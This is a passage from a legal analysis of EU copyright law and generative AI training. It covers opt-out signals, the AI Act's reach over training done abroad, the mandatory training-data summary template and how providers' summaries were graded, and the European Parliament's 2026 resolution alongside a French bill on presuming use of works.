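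On training, however, the Court may follow Szpunar and decline to answer. He wrote that he would sometimes express only "a provisional view" on the hypothetical questions and might refine it in later cases. Those cases may already exist, as João Pedro Quintais points to two more references from Hungarian courts on generative AI and copyright, *Manchester United Fanatics Klub* (C-806/26) and *Mobilguru* (C-829/26), in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026). So providers that rely on the exception have the stronger argument, but no binding ruling from the Court of Justice.

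### What counts as an opt-out

If the exception covers training, the opt-out is the main protection rightsholders have left. A recital in the directive says that for publicly available online content, only machine-readable opt-outs should count as appropriate. It gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples, as does Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training*. The second example has caused trouble ever since, because terms and conditions are ordinary prose and a simple crawler cannot understand a phrase like "no automated copying".

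The Hamburg courts disagreed about whether a reservation in plain language is enough. The Regional Court, in remarks that did not decide the case, was inclined to accept one, partly because providers are expected under the AI Act to find opt-outs with state-of-the-art technologies. The appeal court rejected the agency's terms because Kneschke had not shown that the technology of 2021 could process them. Szpunar's position lies between the two. According to Cornelißen, he accepts robots.txt and would accept terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand them.

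On this approach, whether a reservation of rights is valid depends on the technology available at the time. The sentence that failed to protect a photograph in 2021 might protect it today, because language models can easily read terms of use. This creates a problem for providers that reuse old datasets. Suppose a company collected a website's articles in 2021, ignored a reservation written in prose that no crawler could read at the time, and copies the same articles into a new training run in 2026. The new run makes new copies, so the publisher can argue that the company must check again for a reservation. No court has settled the point, and a careful copyright policy would address it.

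A publisher whose robots.txt names only the crawlers it knows about leaves the others free to copy. In a case that the Amsterdam District Court decided in October 2024, publishers had used robots.txt to turn away a list of named AI crawlers. The defendant, a news monitoring service called HowardsHome, used none of those crawlers, and the court did not accept that the publishers had reserved their rights against it. Szpunar also accepts Google-Extended, a name that publishers can put in robots.txt to refuse certain AI uses by Google while staying in its search results, but that name has no effect on other companies.

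A shared signal would help. In December 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on which signals could go on a published list of generally agreed ones, as the Code envisages. Separately, Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to honour a common robots.txt signal against AI training. That signal covers only training, so even if a publisher uses it, chatbots can still retrieve its articles live for their answers.

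Signatories can use the Commission's list to decide which opt-out signals their crawlers should recognise, but an opt-out in a format missing from the list may still be valid under Article 4(3).

### Training outside the EU

Everything so far assumes that EU copyright law applies to the copying. Suppose instead that the American provider ignores the German news publisher's robots.txt file, copies the 20,000 articles to a server in Virginia, trains its model there, and then sells access to the model across the EU.

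Recital 106 of the AI Act states that every provider placing a model on the EU market should meet the copyright-policy duty, "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training take place. The stated reason is that no provider should gain a competitive advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's own.

The objection starts from the Court of Justice's 1998 ruling in *Nilsson* that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify reading a provision against its wording. The duty must therefore come from Article 53(1)(c), which requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law. That law is territorial, as *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) explains. American law governs the copying in Virginia, so the provider has broken no EU copyright rule by doing it. A policy to comply with EU law would then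 not need to cover that copying, and the recital would be adding a requirement that the Article does not contain. Quintais thinks the recital creates more confusion than clarity, according to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025).

Defenders of the recital answer that the duty regulates the sale of the model in Europe, wherever the training took place. The EU sets similar conditions for other products, such as its ban on selling cosmetics tested on animals. In 2016 the Court held that this ban could apply to ingredients tested outside the EU if the company used the results to show that the product was safe. The wording of the ban did not distinguish between tests done inside and outside the EU, and Article 53(1)(c) makes no such distinction for training.

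The comparison is good but incomplete. The cosmetics law specified the conduct that would keep a product off the market, animal testing, whereas Article 53 refers to compliance with copyright law, which has its own territorial limits. For most of copyright law that difference seems decisive, since a provider can hardly need a policy to comply with rules that do not apply to it.

The market-condition reading is probably right for opt-outs, which the Article singles out, but doubtful for much else. A publisher's robots.txt file expresses the same reservation whether a crawler is run from Virginia or Frankfurt, and lawmakers can require a company to respect it as a condition of selling in Europe. Although a reservation has no legal function where there is no EU exception to withdraw, limiting the duty on that ground would leave it with little meaning for any provider that trains abroad, and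 the Court tends to avoid interpretations that leave a provision with so little effect. *Nilsson* does not rule out this reading, since a recital may help a court choose between two meanings that the wording allows.

On that reading, the AI Office could ask the American provider why its crawler ignored the file, and the Commission could fine the provider if the failure showed that its policy was inadequate or unused. The publisher would still have no claim in a German court for the copying in Virginia, though it could try suing in the United States under American law. A competitor that trained in Frankfurt on the same articles would face both enforcement by the Commission and a claim for damages, so providers that train abroad would keep an advantage despite recital 106's aim of a level playing field.

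Getty Images met this obstacle in Britain, whose copyright law is also territorial. It sued Stability AI in London over the training of an image generator, but dropped that part of the claim during the 2025 trial because it could not show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. The High Court then rejected the argument that the model itself was an infringing copy. A week later, the Munich court found copies of song lyrics inside OpenAI's models. If the Munich view prevails in the EU, a provider that trained its model in Virginia and put a copy on a Frankfurt server would be copying, in Germany, any protected texts the model had memorised. EU copyright law would still not reach the use of articles from which the model had learned only general patterns.

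At the March 2026 hearing, EU judges asked whether Google's training abroad escapes copyright rules, according to Preiss (2026) in *Gemini chatbot does not memorize copyrighted articles, Google tells EU judges*. TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* says that Szpunar also questioned Google about territoriality and the place of training. His opinion treats protection against training outside the EU as a hypothetical question, so the Court can decide the case without resolving it. But he concludes that applying the press publishers' right to Gemini's answers is consistent with territoriality, and that a chatbot can make a publication available to the public in the relevant part of the EU. On this reasoning, a provider that serves readers in the EU comes within reach of EU law even if it trains its model elsewhere.

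## What developers must disclose about training data, and Parliament's call for new law

A rightsholder who sues over training must first show that the provider used the work, and usually only the provider can see the training data. In the European cases so far, claimants have had to find evidence elsewhere. Kneschke could trace his photograph because LAION publishes its dataset, and GEMA got ChatGPT to reproduce its members' lyrics. Like Company had no such evidence about training, though Szpunar was willing to presume that the chatbot's answers had used the company's articles.

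Under the EU's 2004 enforcement directive, a court can order a provider to hand over evidence only after the claimant has presented all reasonably available evidence. A novelist whose book the model never quotes may have none. The training-data summary is meant to help people in that position.

### What counts as "sufficiently detailed"

Article 53(1)(d) requires a "sufficiently detailed summary", although any summary leaves things out. Under Recital 107, the summary should be detailed enough to help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests exercise and enforce their rights, with due account of trade secrets. It should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", for example by listing the main data collections and describing other sources in narrative form. These examples favour providers because they concern collections of data rather than individual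 works.

Expectations for disclosure were higher at first. Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) predicted that the Act would force companies to reveal more about their training data, one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. The AI Office consulted on a disclosure template that summer and received over 430 responses. Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* described the Office's preliminary proposals as another key point of dispute between developers and rightsholders.

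The European Commission published the final template on 24 July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Unlike the Code, the template is mandatory. A provider must publish its summary by the time it places the model on the EU market, and must update the summary if further training changes the content.

### The template, part by part

The first part identifies the provider and the model and gives the amount of training data for each type of content as one of three ranges. For text, the middle range runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), so one model in that range could have been trained on up to 10,000 times as much text as another. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own template, criticised these broad ranges in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* and said that the AI Office had watered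 down much of the detail.

The second part covers the sources of the data.

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset, meaning one that exceeds 3% of all the public data used for a type of content; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether any licences exist, and for which types of content |
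| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour; collection period; kinds of site; a list of the top domains |
| User data | Whether the provider trained on users' interactions with the model or its other services, and which services |
| AI-generated data | Names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market; information about any others |

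A final row for other sources, such as digitised books or data from hired labellers, requires only a narrative description.

In the third part of the template, the provider describes how it removes illegal content and respects opt-outs. It also describes the methods that third-party dataset suppliers followed to respect opt-outs. The Code's drafters had dropped a commitment for providers to check such suppliers, so the template goes further than the Code on this point.

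The rule on domains matters most to rightsholders. A provider must list the top 10% of the domain names it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized firms must list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. A large provider that scraped one million domains would list 100,000 and omit 900,000, though its list might still cover most of the text it collected. A small or medium-sized firm that scraped the same number would list 1,000.

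MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this rule. The Commission's wording adds to the confusion because its notice describes a summary of top domains "in a summarised narrative form", while the template requires a list of names and gives "example.com" as a sample entry. The rule applies only to sites that the provider scraped or had others scrape on its behalf. Common Crawl's web archive counts as a public dataset, so a provider that relied entirely on it would name the archive but no websites.

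### What a photographer or a publisher could learn

Suppose a photographer keeps 300 pictures on her own website and sells others through a stock agency. She would learn two things from a complete summary: the crawler's name, which would let her block it in future, and the months in which it collected data. Her own domain would probably fall below the cutoff for listing, so its absence would not show whether the provider had copied her pictures. The agency's domain might well be listed, which would make it likely that the provider had copied some of the agency's pictures, but she still could not tell whether hers were among them.

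A large newspaper would do better. If its domain is on the list, it can compare the collection period with the date of its opt-out and search its server logs for the crawler. It would not learn which articles the provider used, but it might have enough evidence to ask a court to order disclosure.

The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that the template will help rightsholders assess how far providers have respected the conditions for lawful text and data mining. This is plausible for the newspaper but hardly true for the photographer. For sites below the cutoff, the notice recommends that providers answer requests about whether they scraped a particular domain, but providers are not required to do so.

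### Trade secrets and the demand for a list of works

Rightsholders, who rejected the template along with the Code, want to know which works a provider used. Providers object that their choice of data is a trade secret. The Commission answered that a list of individual works would go beyond the "summary" that Article 53 requires. It asks for little detail about licensed data, because the rightsholders concerned are parties to the contracts, and for more about datasets that anyone can download. Providers do not have to reveal the exact mix of sources.

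The Commission's reading of "summary" is sound, but trade secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding domain names. Competitors can crawl the same public websites, and much of a developer's advantage comes from how it filters and combines the data. The template does not require developers to disclose those methods.

The practical objection to listing works is also weaker than it sounds, at least for scraped material, since LAION's huge dataset is a published list of links. But links do not identify works or their owners. One news page may contain a reporter's article and an agency's photograph, and because copyright needs no registration, the provider would often not know whose work it was listing.

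### Who has published a summary

Most large developers did not publish the required summaries of their training data until enforcement was close. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only brief descriptions of training data from OpenAI, Google and Mistral for models they had released since the duty began. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 are dated 29 and 30 July 2026, just before the Commission gained the power to impose fines.

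The best evidence on the summaries' quality comes from researchers who grade them. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, split the template into 242 questions, each about one piece of information. They scored each answer 1 if it was sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not, and gave important questions more weight. They then averaged the scores into two grades, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether readers can find and understand it).

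In January 2026 they found four labelled summaries, all from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The Swiss model Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. When asked whether it had used public data to train the model, Microsoft answered that it follows all laws on personal information.

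By early December 2026, the researchers' website, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries. It also listed 46 models that, according to a preliminary analysis, needed a summary but had none, including OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1. Some well-known developers received low grades.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
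| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Signing the Code makes little visible difference here. Meta, which refused to sign, has the same grades as Anthropic, which signed.

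These grades involve judgement, because the researchers chose the weights themselves and a second person checked the first person's scores instead of scoring independently. Outsiders also cannot check whether what a provider wrote is true. A high grade may also mean that there was little to disclose. Bria AI, which reported training only on licensed data, earned an A for usefulness because the template requires so little information about licences.

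The gaps are easier to verify. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August 2026 that none of the 39 summaries found by then named the specific websites the provider had crawled. Most providers that used Common Crawl, a web archive published in dated releases, did not state which release they used. A publisher would need the date to look for its own pages.

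OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has both gaps. The template asks for domain names, but OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". The summary names Common Crawl without a version or a link. It gives the collection period for scraped data as March 2013 to May 2026. That period begins more than two years before OpenAI existed and ten years before the company published the name of its crawler, GPTBot, so that websites could block it. The summary does not explain who collected the earliest material. Given the template's wording, the answer about domains looks like a breach. The AI Office could settle this point fairly easily, because it can check whether a provider filled in the form correctly without having to examine any individual works.

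Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Office had asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Press reports before August had suggested that it would leave copyright until later. Commissioner Virkkunen said the companies had not published a summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

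### Parliament's resolution of March 2026

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament called for rules that would go much further. Axel Voss, a German member of its Legal Affairs Committee, prepared the resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026). It does not bind the Commission, which alone can propose such legislation.

Parliament makes its boldest demand on disclosure only in the preamble: transparency "must consist of an itemised list" of each protected item used for training. Its actual requests, in the numbered paragraphs, are more cautious. Parliament asks the Commission to propose "transparency and source documentation", which providers would give to a trusted intermediary such as the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), and to keep improving the template. It also wants the EUIPO to keep a list of opt-outs. The numbered paragraphs do not propose a European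 register of every copyrighted work used in training, although Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026) described the proposal that way.

The text is also inconsistent on trade secrets. According to the preamble, mere information about the third-party content a company used is not a trade secret under EU law. Paragraph 12 nevertheless calls for the Commission to take "due account" of trade secrets when it designs record-keeping duties for crawlers. Paragraph 12 is the safer guide to the law, since a carefully chosen collection of sources can have commercial value because competitors don't know what is in it.

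Parliament asks the Commission to assess a small number of standard machine-readable formats for opting out, with the EUIPO listing the opt-outs. New tools must not override opt-outs that rightsholders have already made. The list would help photographers whose pictures circulate on other people's websites, provided that it identified works and not just web addresses.

Parliament wants the Commission to examine how providers could pay immediately for past uses, in proportion to the value of the works. It rejects a global licence to train in exchange for a flat-rate payment. For future uses it favours voluntary licences, including collective ones negotiated sector by sector. It wants stronger protection for press publishers, who should have full control over training on their content and whose express consent should be required for uses beyond training, such as chatbots that retrieve articles.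 Parliament also asks the Commission to consider making AI providers compensate news outlets from which they demonstrably divert traffic and revenue.

Parliament says that EU copyright law should apply to the training of any generative model offered in the EU, even if the training takes place abroad, and that models that do not comply should be kept off the market. This goes well beyond recital 106, which concerns only providers' copyright policies. Parliament presents its position as an interpretation of territoriality, but a resolution cannot change what the directives cover. A publisher could rely on such a rule only if lawmakers enacted it or the Court of Justice adopted the same interpretation.

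Parliament viewed the Code more favourably than the rightsholders had. It welcomed the copyright chapter's "direction of travel" and urged signatories to publish their policies and handle complaints within fixed times. It also credited the chapter with commitments on dataset documentation, although the final chapter contains none.

### A presumption that works were used

Paragraph 24 contains the request that would most help rightsholders prove their claims. If a provider had not fully met the transparency duties that Parliament wants, a court would presume that the provider had used the claimant's work for training or for generating answers. The provider could rebut this presumption by proving that it had not used the work. If the rightsholder won, the provider would also pay the reasonable costs of enforcement.

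Under such a rule, the photographer would no longer need to find her pictures in a dataset she can't see. The provider would have to search its records instead, and there is a good case for giving it that burden because no one else can search them. The condition "fully" is harsher because, read literally, it could let one missing dataset name trigger the presumption for every work, including works unconnected with the omission. A fairer version would apply the presumption only where the missing information could have shown whether the provider used the work.

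A presumption of use would not establish infringement either. If the text-and-data-mining exception covers training, the photographer would still have to rely on a valid opt-out or on the provider's unlawful access to the picture. Proof that a provider used a picture also doesn't show where it made the copy. Without Parliament's proposed change to territoriality, a company that trains in Virginia could accept the presumption and still argue that EU copyright law did not apply.

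### The Commission's review, and a French bill

Parliament asked for an urgent assessment of whether existing copyright law is adequate, "without presupposing the need for legislative revision". The Commission was due to review the 2019 Copyright Directive in any case, from June 2026 at the earliest. The European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis* announced a targeted consultation, which followed a call for evidence and ran from 29 September to 3 November, the day of Szpunar's opinion. The consultation covered AI, live-event piracy, payments to music performers and producers, and scientific research, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The Commission is still asking whether new measures are needed.

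Support for parts of Parliament's programme extends beyond rightsholders. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the open licences, wrote a list of points for the consultation, *Key Issues* (2026), which calls for an EU registry of opt-outs and for best practices on the training-data summary. But Creative Commons would prefer a levy that supports open information generally over a new right to remuneration.

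New EU legislation would take time. The Commission proposed the current directive in September 2016, and member states had until June 2021 to write it into national law. National parliaments can change the rules on proof sooner. France has pressed for transparency since the template was being prepared, when Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal (2024) reported on it for the council that advises the culture minister on copyright. In December 2025, French senators tabled a bill under which a court would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if some indication made this plausible, unless the provider proved otherwise.

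The French condition is narrower than Parliament's. An incomplete summary would not trigger the presumption by itself, but a chatbot's close paraphrase of a novel might. EU law seems to allow such a rule, because the 2004 enforcement directive lets member states give rightsholders more favourable means of enforcement. A national duty to publish more than the AI Act requires would be easier to challenge, since the Act sets a common template for the whole EU. If France enacted the presumption and Germany did not, a novelist in Paris could bring a claim on evidence that would fail in Munich against the same provider and model.
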